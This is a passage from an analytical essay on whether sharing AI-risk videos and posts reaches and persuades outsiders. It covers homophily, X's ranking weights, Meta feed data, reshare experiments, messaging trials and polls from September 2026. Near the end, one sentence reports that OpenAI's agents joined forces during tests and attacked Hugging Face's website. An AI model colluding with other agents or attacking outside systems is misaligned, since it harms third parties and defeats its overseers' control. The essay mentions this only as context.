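Homophily on AI risk could grow. *Tweeting from left to right* (Barberá, Jost and colleagues, 2015) estimated the politics of 3.8 million Twitter users and followed nearly 150 million tweets on 12 subjects. People mostly exchanged information with others of similar politics about the 2012 presidential election and the 2013 government shutdown, but not about the Boston Marathon bombing or the Super Bowl. Discussion of the Newtown school shooting began as a national conversation and later polarised. AI risk may be going the same way, more slowly, as the gap in YouGov's polls has opened only since 2023.

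Tyagi, Babcock and colleagues (2020), in *Polarizing Tweets on Climate Change*, collected 1.4 million tweets around the United Nations climate conference of December 2018 and used hashtags to sort users into believers and disbelievers in human-caused warming. Users in each camp mostly retweeted their own side. They mentioned the other camp more often than they retweeted it, and the researchers suggest some of these mentions were attempts to call out or malign the other side.

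Reposts about AI risk may travel beyond people who agree more often than this pattern suggests. Only about 18,000 of the roughly one million users in the data, under 2%, could be sorted by hashtag, and people who tag a tweet #ClimateHoax are hardly typical. The other 98% are closer to the outsiders whom a sharer of AI risk content hopes to reach. The hostile group is also probably smaller for AI risk, because many outsiders have no strong view on it.

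On AI, people probably cluster by profession and interest more than by political party. Someone who works on AI, or reads about it for pleasure, probably knows others who do. The platform also matters, because people form ties for different reasons on each. Bakshy and colleagues note that Facebook friendships mostly come from school, family and work, while politically interested Twitter users tend to connect over shared topics. If the nurse starts posting about AI on X, the strangers who follow her will largely be people who already like reading about it, whereas her Facebook friends connected with her before she cared about the subject.

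### A researcher in Berkeley and a nurse

In this example, which again uses invented figures and the strict sense of concern that applies to 10% of the population, two people share the same video. An AI safety researcher in Berkeley has 300 contacts, of whom 255 are concerned, so his index is 0.83 and he has 45 outsiders. The nurse has no colleagues in the field, and 39 of her 300 contacts are concerned, so her index is 0.03 and she has 261 outsiders, nearly six times as many.

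The researcher may be more persuasive per person. His 45 outsiders are probably relatives and old friends, and they know that he understands the subject. To match the nurse, though, he would have to be almost six times as likely to change the mind of each outsider who sees the post. His other 255 contacts have probably come across the video already. He might do better to skip the public post and send the video to his parents. (On the norm route a like-minded audience may be an advantage.)

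The nurse may also be less inclined to post. Marie and Petersen (2025), in *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media*, compared the news that 1,308 American Twitter users had shared with what those users said about their followers' politics. Their model predicts about 48 shares of news favouring the user's own side when followers seem most like-minded, and about 8 when they seem most opposed. This pattern could also arise because people attract followers who like what they post, so Marie and Petersen also ran experiments.

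In one of these, 1,735 people imagined being in a Facebook hobby group whose members were either strong Democrats or strong Republicans. They were more willing to share news that suited their own side when the group agreed with them. Another experiment, with 1,637 people, added a politically mixed group, where willingness to share was between the levels for the other two groups. Participants' main reasons for sharing were that a story was true or fitted their moral convictions, but they were more likely to mention being liked as a reason when the group agreed with them.

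Whether this applies to AI risk depends on how people see the subject. The first experiment included two neutral stories about science and technology, and the audience made no detectable difference to people's willingness to share them. If a warning about AI feels like science news, a mixed audience should do little to discourage the nurse from sharing it. If it feels like taking sides, she may keep quiet while the Berkeley researcher posts freely to people who agree with him. AI risk content would then reach fewer outsiders than the average person's contact list suggests, because the people who know the most outsiders would share the least. Two stories are weak evidence either way, and both experiments measured what people said they would share rather than what they actually shared.

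### Acquaintances

Even for the researcher, homophily is probably weaker among acquaintances than among close friends. The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in 1973 that acquaintances, or *weak ties*, are especially useful for passing on news, because close friends tend to know each other and hear the same things. An acquaintance has different friends and can connect two groups that would otherwise have no contact.

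*Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (Bakshy, Adamic and Messing, 2015) summarises a 2012 paper from Facebook, which concluded that much of the information people see and share on the site comes from weak ties, the friends they interact with less often. This may be partly because people have more weak ties than close friends. Someone with 300 contacts might have 15 close friends, and the other 285 can supply most of the news even if each one has little influence.

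A man the nurse trained with ten years ago is a more promising viewer than her best friend, who has already heard about AI over dinner. But he has less reason to trust her judgement or spend five minutes on her post, and he may not see it at all if the ranking system favours the people she talks to most. The weak-tie argument explains how news reaches a new circle, but it gives less reason to think that anyone there will be persuaded.

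### Borrowing someone else's audience

Campaign groups face the researcher's problem to a greater degree, because nearly everyone who follows an AI safety organisation has already heard its message. Some now pay to reach other people's followers. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel got a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million.

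These figures count views, so they don't measure how many outsiders watched. Science viewers are also a selected group, and some of them will have heard the argument before. A sponsored creator may not agree with the sponsor, either. Green said that he leans towards thinking it "silly" to expect AI to kill everyone, though he takes the other side seriously. His viewers may trust the episode more because of this, or they may come to share his doubts.

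Other programmes support creators who already have an audience, or pay for new projects. The Frame Fellowship asks creators to devote 60% of their output for eight weeks to AI's effects on society, which can include job losses as well as catastrophe. Its fellows have included former climate activists and a creator who moved from BookTok, TikTok's book community. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 projects through a digital media accelerator since last year and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

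Janet Oganah, a fellow who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, has an audience that is about 70% women and includes people in Britain, East Africa and the African diaspora. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that being in San Francisco "makes you realize who is not in the room". She mostly discusses AI in terms of work and jobs, a focus that may suit outsiders better than extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI, behind job losses and effects on human relationships.

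An individual can reach other people's audiences without paying. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety non-profit Palisade Research, practised explaining extinction risk to strangers in bars, airports and Ubers, where he had little control over who sat next to him. If the rules allow it, the nurse could post the video in a group for nurses or for parents at her child's school, with a line about why it might interest them. She could also send it to the man she trained with and ask him to share it if he thinks it is good. Using the earlier figures, his repost would go to 280 outsiders, compared with 180 for a concerned friend's.

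## How ranking systems decide who sees a share

Even if most of the nurse's contacts are outsiders, few of them may see her video. Each time a contact opens the app, the platform's ranking system selects which posts to show that person. Her cousin may scroll through twenty posts, and the nurse's video competes for one of those places with everything else the platform could show.

### From millions of posts to one feed

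Most large platforms fill a feed in roughly the same way. Software first collects *candidates*, the posts it might show a given user. A model then scores each candidate by predicting how the user would react to it. The system sorts the candidates by score and removes some, such as posts the user has already seen or that break the platform's rules.

X has published much of the code that does this. In the May 2026 version of its documentation, X describes two sources of candidates for its default feed, called For You: accounts the user follows, and a search through posts from the whole of X. A model that uses the same technology as the chatbot Grok then predicts the probability of each possible reaction, such as a like, a reply or a repost. If $p_i$ is the predicted probability of reaction $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight X gives to that reaction, the post's score for that user is

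$$w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots + w_kp_k.$$

Reactions that X wants more of have positive weights. Signs of annoyance, such as pressing "not interested", have negative ones.

Twitter was already using the formula when it published part of its ranking code in 2023. NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* quotes Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, who calculated that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like counted half as much as a retweet. He thought this emphasis on replies was very similar to Facebook's.

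The most recent account of the current weights is *X AI Algorithm Update* by Mick, an X user who reads each release of the code with the help of the AI model Claude. It covers a release from around the start of December 2026, and X has not confirmed his reading. He reports a weight of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested", so one "not interested" cancels almost 79 likes.

A ratio that large makes it hard to reach outsiders. Suppose the model predicts that the nurse's worried colleague has a 10% chance of liking her post and a 1 in 5,000 chance of pressing "not interested". On those two reactions alone, the post scores $0.0708 - 0.0111$, or about 0.06, for the colleague. For the cousin, who has never shown any interest in AI, suppose the chances are 4% and 1 in 1,000. She is forty times as likely to like the post as to reject it, yet it scores $0.0283 - 0.0557$, or about −0.03,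 for her. The real formula has about thirty terms, and other reactions could bring the score above zero, but even a small risk of annoying someone can lower it substantially.

These weights multiply predictions about one viewer at a time, so the video doesn't gain 0.708 points when the nurse likes it. Her like helps the video only if it changes what the model predicts for other people. It may well do so, since X's documentation lists engagement counts among the data that the system attaches to each candidate post.

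The exact numbers also go out of date quickly. By Mick's count, the weight on "not interested" was −43.2 in August and took four more values by early December. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* made the same point about the 2023 code, which Twitter revised within days or weeks of publication. That code already gave negative feedback a high weight.

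X made a much larger release in August 2026, and ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reported that outside researchers had trained and run the scoring model. X kept some parts private. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reported that these include the Grok systems that predict whether a post breaks the rules, and that X fears spammers would learn to evade those systems if it published them.

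Code has a more basic limit as evidence. *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, a comment from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that X's biases no longer appear as lines in the code because the model has learned them from users' reactions. The nurse can look up how much weight X gives a like, but she can't find out from the code which of her contacts the model predicts will like a warning about AI. X is also testing a page where users can check whether labels on their posts limit their reach. Only some users who posted at least ten times in the previous month can use it, which excludes someone who shares one video in an evening.

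### Reposts, links and requests to share

X claimed in an earlier version of its documentation that it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" and relied on the model instead. In Mick's reading, many fixed rules remain, and several affect people who share AI risk content.

The most important one is that X's For You feed shows users original posts by people they don't follow, but never those people's reposts or replies. If the nurse reposts something, only her followers can see the repost in that feed, but if she writes her own post, with a line about why the subject frightens her, X may also show it to strangers.

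X shows some new original posts by accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers to strangers, at around sixteenth place in their feeds. It uses early likes to choose these posts, and the boost lasts for a post's first two hours or first 200 views. Mick also found that a post's first like and its 32nd like each open another way for strangers to find it. If he is right, liking an obscure warning soon after it goes up might do more for its reach among strangers than reposting it the next day. For You stops showing the post after 48 hours.

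X also now labels posts that push people to reply, share or click, and a labeled post gets no credit for the predicted reactions it tries to get. Mick couldn't confirm that the penalty is in force, because one switch is missing from the public code, but he thinks it probably is. So a campaign post that ends with "please share this before it's too late" may get less reach than the same post without the request.

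At the time of that release, X had also written two rules that it had not switched on. One would show only the best-scoring copy when several accounts post the same image, so supporters posting the same meme would compete with each other. The other would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it had more than seven reposts per 100 likes, or far more link clicks than usual. X calls this measure "negativity". It could lower the scores of warnings about AI, since people may want to pass on a post about human extinction without liking it.

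Links probably hurt a post even without a rule against them. Mick's long list of things that lower a score includes no general penalty for links. But a user who follows a link leaves the post before liking or replying to it, and a click has a weight of only 0.274. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, gave a similar explanation in October 2025, saying that the web page covers the post and people forget to react. The nurse may therefore reach more people by putting an article's main point in the post itself, which would also help anyone who never opens the link.

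### How little of a feed comes from friends

The best evidence about what people see on Facebook and Instagram comes from a lawsuit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition regulator, accused Meta of holding a monopoly over apps for keeping up with friends and family. Meta argued that its apps now compete with TikTok and YouTube, and it won in November 2025. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that friends' content accounts for 17% of the time Americans spend on Facebook and 7% on Instagram, and that most of the rest goes to short videos by strangers.

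The court also reported that friends' original posts make up fewer than 15% of the posts users see in Facebook's main feed, and 5% on Instagram. Another Meta document gives 25% for Facebook, which the court suggests may include posts that friends reshared. If so, about one post in ten in the feed is something a friend passed on, like the nurse's video.

These figures are for January 2025 and come from Meta's own records. Meta's defence depended on showing that friends' posts no longer mattered much, but internal emails from years before the trial describe the same shift. In the two years before January 2025, the share of time spent on friends' content fell by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram.

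One reason is that friend lists go stale. People join Facebook, add everyone they know, and ten years later still have someone they met once at a party. One complaint in a Meta executive thread was that many people's lists weren't "filled with the people they want to hear from". This makes old acquaintances less likely to carry a warning into new circles. The man the nurse trained with ten years ago has probably stopped reacting to her posts, which makes the system less likely to show him this one.

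People also post less in public than they used to, so Meta has fewer posts by friends to show. According to an Instagram document, the company was "running out" of them. That may help the nurse a little, because her video competes with fewer posts from her friends' other friends. But it still has to outrank the most engaging video the system can find among millions.

### Private forwards that reach strangers

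People still share content, even as public posts have declined. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, a typical user now scrolls through recommended videos and sends the good ones to a friend or a group chat. The court attributes this partly to smartphones, which made group chats easy, and partly to people becoming less keen to post to hundreds of acquaintances at once.

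On Instagram, a private forward can also affect what strangers see. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, has repeatedly told creators to pay attention to *sends per reach*, the number of times people send a post to someone divided by the number who saw it. In January 2025 he named watch time, likes and sends as the three most important signals. He said likes matter slightly more for reaching a creator's followers and sends slightly more for reaching everyone else.

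So when the nurse sends a video to her cousin, she also gives Instagram a reason to recommend it to people she has never met. Her forward makes more difference when fewer people have already seen the video. If 200 people have seen it and one has forwarded it, hers doubles the forwarding rate from 0.5% to 1%. If 100,000 people have seen it and 1,000 have forwarded it, hers raises the rate from 1% to 1.001%.

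Mosseri hasn't said how much weight Instagram gives to sends, and one extra send may make no difference even to an obscure video. X's ranking system also seems to favor posts that people share privately. In Mick's list, sending a post by direct message has a weight of 5 and copying its link to share it has 20, compared with 0.708 for a like.

Through the information route, a private forward may therefore inform more people than the one who received it. It has no extra effect through the norm route, because strangers who get the recommendation don't learn who sent the video.

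### Does ranking favour alarming posts?

A model that predicts reactions will favour posts that provoke them, and a warning that everyone might die is provocative. It is harder to say whether ranking helps such posts in practice. The main experiments compare a ranked feed with a *chronological feed*, which shows the newest posts first.

The largest experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), took place around the 2020 American election. The researchers worked with Meta to give a random half of their volunteers a chronological feed for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on each of Facebook and Instagram. Those with chronological feeds spent much less time on the apps and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw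 less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Their political attitudes didn't detectably change.

For the nurse, the findings about content matter more than the null result on attitudes. Facebook's ranking showed people less material from moderate friends and mixed sources than a feed of the newest posts did, which suggests that it narrowed audiences somewhat. It also showed them less political content, and a video calling for a pause in AI development could easily count as political. But Meta announced in January 2025 that it would treat political posts from accounts people follow like other posts, and would recommend more political content to users who seemed to want it, so a result from 2020 is a poor guide to how Facebook would treat the nurse's video now.

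An experiment on X had a different result. Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) summarises the 2023 study, in which Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative in their policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists. People who moved the other way hardly changed.

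That asymmetry helps explain why the 2020 study found no effect on attitudes, as it only tested what happens when people *leave* a ranked feed. By then they may already have followed accounts that ranking led them to, and they would keep seeing those accounts in date order. According to Nature Asia's longer Japanese summary, X's ranking showed more posts by political activists and ranked traditional news outlets lower. If that still holds, a campaigner's post about AI might reach more people than a newspaper article making the same point.

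The best test of whether ranking favours anger was also run in 2023. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked Twitter users to rate posts the ranking had picked for them and posts from their chronological feed. The ranking picked more emotionally charged posts and more posts hostile to the other political side, and readers said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users didn't prefer the political posts the ranking picked.

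None of these studies covered AI risk posts, and fear of a technology is different from anger at political opponents. But a sharer can easily turn that fear into anger by replacing "Researchers don't know how to control systems smarter than we are" with "tech billionaires are gambling with your children's lives", which gives the reader someone to hate. Based on the 2023 evidence, the second version would probably get more reach, which partly supports the complaint from within effective altruism that ranking favors the crudest form of an idea.

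There is some reason to think that X now promotes angry posts less than it did then. By Mick's reading, once X labels a post as insulting to a person, it never shows the post to people who don't follow its author. The heavy weight on "not interested" should also limit the reach of posts that upset as many people as they excite. Leibniz-HBI argues the opposite in its comment, saying that the model has learned to favour emotional and insulting posts because they draw quick reactions, but it gives no measurements. Settling this would require a new audit of the 2026 system.

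### Thirty viewers out of 300

Ranking can add to the effect of homophily by showing a post to fewer outsiders. In the homophily example, one sharer has 120 concerned contacts and 180 outsiders. If the platform showed her post to 30 of them and everyone had the same chance of seeing it, 18 of the viewers would be outsiders. But concerned contacts have probably liked or watched similar posts before, so the system may favor them. If it were three times as likely to show the post to a concerned contact as to an outsider, the 120 concerned contacts would count as 360 against the 180 outsiders, and only 10 of the 30 viewers would be outsiders.

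In general, if a fraction $f$ of the contacts are outsiders, and the system is $r$ times as likely to show the post to a concerned contact, the fraction of outsiders among the viewers is

$$\frac{f}{f + r(1-f)}.$$

The same tilt affects people very differently depending on who their contacts are.

| Sharer | Outsiders among 300 contacts | Outsiders among 30 viewers, equal chances | Outsiders among 30 viewers, $r = 3$ |
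|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of contacts concerned | 180 | 18 | 10 |
| The nurse | 261 | 26 | 21 |
| The Berkeley researcher | 45 | 4 or 5 | 1 or 2 |

The nurse had nearly six times as many outsiders as the researcher before ranking, and has about twelve times as many after it. The researcher's public posts reach few people outside his field, which strengthens the case for sending the video to his parents directly.

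The factor of three is a guess, and it may be much too high. In their 2014 Facebook data, Bakshy and colleagues also found that ranking reduced the news people saw from the other political side by only 5% for conservatives and 8% for liberals. An effect of that size would leave the first sharer with about 17 outsiders instead of 18. But Facebook's feed in 2014 consisted mostly of friends' posts. Today's systems choose from far more posts and predict individual tastes in much more detail, so a larger effect seems likely.

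With ten outsiders among the viewers, the sharer would need about 25 posts to get one new person to act, instead of the ten in the first estimate of what one post achieves. Both figures use the same invented rates.

A recommended video, by contrast, reaches mostly outsiders. Suppose a platform shows a video about AI risk to 10,000 strangers in a country where 10% of people are concerned in the strict sense, with the same threefold tilt towards concerned people. Outsiders would still make up three quarters of the viewers, or 7,500 people, because the platform draws on the whole population rather than one worried person's friends. The tilt might be steeper, since a system with millions of users can select the people who watch this sort of video. But it would have to be 27 to one before outsiders made up only a quarter of the audience.

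Successful AI risk videos get most of their viewers this way. The *AI 2027* video, for example, got 96% of its views from within YouTube. These viewers are strangers to the people who share the video, so their views serve the information route but do almost nothing for the norm route.

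## Whether seeing shared content changes what people believe

Suppose the ranking system shows the nurse's video to ten outsiders, and two of them, her cousin and an old classmate, watch it to the end. For the information route to work, the video must then change what they know or think. The cousin might only notice that people argue about AI risk. She might learn facts, such as what researchers mean by losing control of an AI system. She might form an opinion, such as that governments should pause the most advanced development. Or she might start to rank AI above other issues, so that it affects how she votes. Researchers call this last outcome *salience*.

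The four do not always go together. The classmate may already know a good deal about AI risk and think it is nonsense, while the cousin may be convinced of the danger and still care more about her rent. Evidence from elections suggests that shared posts teach people facts more readily than they change opinions. Experiments on AI risk give more reason to think opinions can change, but the participants had agreed to read the material.

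### Three months without reshares

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran the closest thing to a direct test of sharing in *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*. For three months around the 2020 American election, they removed every reshared post from the Facebook feeds of a random group of volunteers and left a control group's feeds unchanged. If reshares inform or persuade people, the two groups should have ended up with different knowledge or opinions.

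Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school at Guess's university, reports a sample of 23,000 users. R Street Institute's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?* instead reports 7,730 people who answered the surveys and shared data about their Facebook use, out of more than 14 million who saw an invitation. On either count, well under 1% took part, and those who did may have been unusual.

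The group without reshares saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. They clicked and reacted less overall, and clicked on partisan news less often. They also knew less about the news, by about 0.07 standard deviations, a small drop that would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 47th percentile. Guess and colleagues were unsure how well the result would generalise to all Facebook users. Still, it is the best evidence that reshares tell people things they wouldn't otherwise have known, which is what the simplest version of the information route needs.

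However, removing reshares had no significant effect on political polarisation or any other individual attitude that Guess and colleagues measured, contrary to their expectations.

Meta helped to run the experiment. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, another paper from the same project, reports that Meta and the survey organisation NORC collected the data, and that Meta wrote the code that first processed it. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis plan, the text and whether to publish. Meta therefore couldn't have stopped the publication of a result it disliked, though this doesn't rule out every kind of influence.

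### How large an effect could have gone unnoticed

"No detectable effect" means any effect was too small to distinguish from zero in this experiment. For feelings towards the two parties, the margin of error was about 0.03 standard deviations in either direction, or 1.5 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. So if reshares had changed the answers of one person in a hundred, the experiment probably wouldn't have detected it.

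Changing one mind in a hundred matters to campaigns, which spend large sums to move that many voters. But someone deciding whether to share a video needs to know the effect of one post, and the experiment removed all reshared posts. Suppose each user would normally have seen five political reshares a day. The researchers surveyed people about halfway through, after roughly six weeks, so each person in the treated group would have missed about 200 by then. If seeing all 200 would have changed 1.5 minds in a hundred, one view of one post changes about one mind in 13,000. In the nurse's earlier example, 25 outsiders saw each post, so she would need more than 500 posts to change one mind, compared with just one post in the first estimate.

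The figure of five reshares a day is invented, and the calculation assumes all the posts push the same way, which election posts don't. A user might see one friend's attack on Trump and another's attack on Biden, and the two could cancel out even if each had some effect. Few people share posts arguing that AI is certain to be safe, so a warning about AI has less to cancel it.

The experiment may also understate what reshares do over many years and across a whole society. It changed only what each participant saw, so their friends and family were still exposed. If a friend read a reshared article and talked about it over dinner, the participant could pick up its argument without seeing the post. Facebook had also reduced the amount of partisan content before the experiment began. One critical review estimates that this experiment and two similar ones cut the political content each person saw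 on Facebook by only about 15%. After roughly adjusting for all these differences, it estimates that the total effect of social media on polarisation is perhaps 10 to 20 times what the experiments could measure.

The same review gives other reasons to doubt that social media caused most of America's polarisation. The trend began decades before Facebook, and between 1996 and 2012 polarisation grew most in the groups that used the internet least. The multiplier also doesn't apply to an individual sharer, because it describes what happens when everyone shares for years.

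### Is AI risk like an election?

The best argument for applying the null result to AI risk is the size of the treatment. Someone who sees no reshares for three months misses far more content than the nurse could ever post. If that didn't change people's opinions, one more video seems unlikely to change them.

But most participants had settled on a party long before the study, as in the experiment that cut like-minded content. The nurse's cousin hasn't taken a side on AI, so the first good explanation she hears could affect her more than yet another post about a candidate affects a committed voter.

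This argument was probably stronger in 2023. Most American adults now tell pollsters they are concerned, so many of the rest have probably heard the warning and stayed unconvinced. Others have never been interested. The cousin would be a better prospect than either group, but nobody has measured how many people like her are left.

In the experiment, removing reshares reduced people's knowledge of the news but didn't change their political opinions. Concern about AI can involve both. It is news that some researchers at leading AI companies put the chance of human extinction above one in ten, but whether their employers should stop is a political opinion. A shared post may therefore inform the cousin that experts are worried without doing much to change what she wants done about it. In some cases the fact alone might be enough to change her opinion, particularly if she had assumed that experts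 weren't worried.

### Headlines about extinction

Experiments on AI risk itself give people warnings to read. The three largest, reported by Hoes and Gilardi (2025) in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, had 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in subject but not in tone.

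The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by an average of 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 would result if 28 in every 100 readers moved up one point and the rest didn't change. In the nurse's example, one of the five outsiders who watched the video changed her mind, a rate of 20%. That invented rate looks plausible if changing her mind means a shift as small as from 2 to 3 out of 5, but it is probably much too high if it means going from indifference to real worry.

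Even the modest version may be overstated. When Hoes and Gilardi used a ten-point scale, the average rose by 0.31 points, which is only about half as large a shift relative to the length of the scale. The result was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. The question in the first study was also ambiguous. They asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and later realised that this combined several judgements. Someone can believe that AI is capable of wiping out humanity without believing that it will.

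The article reports no follow-up survey, so we don't know how long the rise lasted. The fieldwork also took place between February and June 2024, when fewer people had heard the warning. Hoes and Gilardi's study had a control group, which Wilson's pilot lacked, so it is much better evidence that reading a warning changes beliefs. However, both studies recruited participants through Prolific and paid them to read.

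The studies were mainly designed to test the common objection that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already causing. There was no consistent sign of this. In the first study, the extinction headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing present harms. In the second, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result fell just short of significance after correction. This difference did not appear in the third, larger study. A sharer who also cares about bias or deepfakes has little reason to worry that a post about extinction will draw attention away from those problems.

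People were already more worried about present harms than about a catastrophe. In the third study, participants in every group rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and thought present harms were more likely within ten years.

Small effects are normal for messages like these. Stanford GSB's *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* describes a team that ranked the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages and found only modest persuasive effects. Brodeur, of the University of Ottawa, reports an online experiment in which negative messages about AI's energy use increased support for regulation. It made little difference whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist. Both were strangers to the reader, so the experiment can't show whether the cousin would give a message more weight because the nurse sent it.

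### Which warnings make people willing to act

Concern is only useful to a campaign if it leads people to act. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, reported a randomised trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. Each read about one of eleven possible harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act on it. On an index that ran up to 100, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of the eleven.

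The top harm scored exactly 100, which suggests that the index shows how the harms compare with each other. A score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. If the groups were equal in size, about 315 people read about each harm, so small gaps in the middle of the ranking may be noise. The gap between 14 and 100 is less likely to be noise. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, so at least some of the willingness was genuine.

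More surprisingly, reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. This may be because people more readily believe in a catastrophe when they can picture how it would happen. If so, the nurse might do better to share a video that follows one chain of events than one that announces the end of humanity. Results for the story of gradual loss of control in Wilson's pilot weakly suggested the same.

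Anger, a sense that the harm was close to home and concern for other people were all associated with willingness to act, while anxiety and fatalism were not. The trial randomised what people read but not how they felt, so people who anger easily may already be more willing to act. Still, the lack of a link with anxiety is a reason to doubt that frightening people with a shared post will do much by itself.

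American respondents gave a similar ranking. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 people in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by messages about children. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did best among 18- to 24-year-olds, who ranked it fourth out of six.

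Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why people in the survey preferred the other messages. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, which makes rapid progress in AI feel unreal. They also engage more with things they can connect to their own lives, and no one has lived through an AI takeover. All three explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't test them. People may also have preferred the other messages because they think extinction is unlikely.

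A more important limit for the nurse is that the study had no group that saw nothing. Respondents had to choose between messages, so one had to come last even if all 18 would have persuaded people. Hoes and Gilardi did have a group that saw nothing, and the extinction headlines moved people more than no headlines did. The two findings are consistent if a warning about extinction moves people a little and a warning about their job moves them more.

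People also misjudge what will move them. Shreedhar, a researcher quoted in LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, asked people which climate messages would motivate them, and they said gentle and polite ones. But in a test on 350,000 people on Facebook, urgent appeals with pictures of climate damage did best. Social Change Lab lists this kind of problem as a risk in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, because messages that work in a controlled setting may fail outside it.

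The messages people share may not be the ones that get them to act. In a study published in 2024, behavioural scientists tested climate messages on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Doom and gloom was the best of their strategies for getting people to share something on social media and the worst for getting them to do anything else. If AI risk content works the same way, the warnings that spread through sharing are poorly suited to getting the people who see them to act.

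Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners should post about jobs instead of extinction. They argue that public pressure over everyday harms would make AI a bigger political issue, and that governments would then pass laws that also reduce the catastrophic risks. Whether the laws would do so depends on what they require. Making an independent body test every powerful model might help with both kinds of harm, but taxing companies that replace workers with software would do little to stop anyone from building a system they can't control. A sharer who thinks the first kind of law is likely has good reason to post about jobs or children. One who wants people to understand the danger of extinction has to mention it at some point, even if people are harder to convince of it.

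### Moving AI up the list

Of the four outcomes, salience matters most to politicians and has the least evidence behind it. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. They also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through every well-publicised warning up to that autumn, and that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Both datasets predate the events of September 2026, and people can worry about something without searching for it.

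Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a British experiment which suggests that reading a single article can raise an issue's salience, at least briefly. Researchers showed 2,573 people one of 100 news articles about disruptive protests and compared them with 649 people who had read none. The environment became more salient for the readers, perhaps unsurprisingly, since they had just read about it. The effect may fade quickly on social media, where someone who sees a shared article will see many posts on other subjects the same evening.

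### Polls before and after September 2026

Any effect of shared posts on beliefs should be easiest to see in the week when Coxon's resignation thread passed 90 million views. The London research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September, less than a week after he posted. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish report on the same poll, adds that 15% saw a very small risk and 7% none. Respondents favoured a pause in AI development by 48% to 31%.

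The best available figure from before the thread is nearly a year older. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity.

We can't tell from the two polls whether concern rose or fell, because the wording differs again, and someone can see a "moderate risk" of extinction without thinking it "somewhat likely". Concern seems to have risen by ten points if we compare that 53% with the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk in September, but to have fallen by 16 points if we compare it with the 37% who saw a significant risk or near certainty.

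YouGov's figures for 2023 and 2026 are a better comparison, and they show concern rising among liberals but not conservatives. However, much else happened in those three years, so the rise may have had causes other than people sharing posts.

Even a perfect pair of polls, asking the same question on 7 and 15 September, couldn't isolate the effect of sharing. Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown came out on 12 September, the day before Public First started asking questions. Bernie Sanders urged Trump to agree a pause with China, and the UN secretary-general called for a slower race. Television and newspapers covered all of it. Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian report on the poll, also points to OpenAI's agents, which had joined forces during tests and attacked Hugging Face's website. People who never use social media would have heard about much of this on the evening news.

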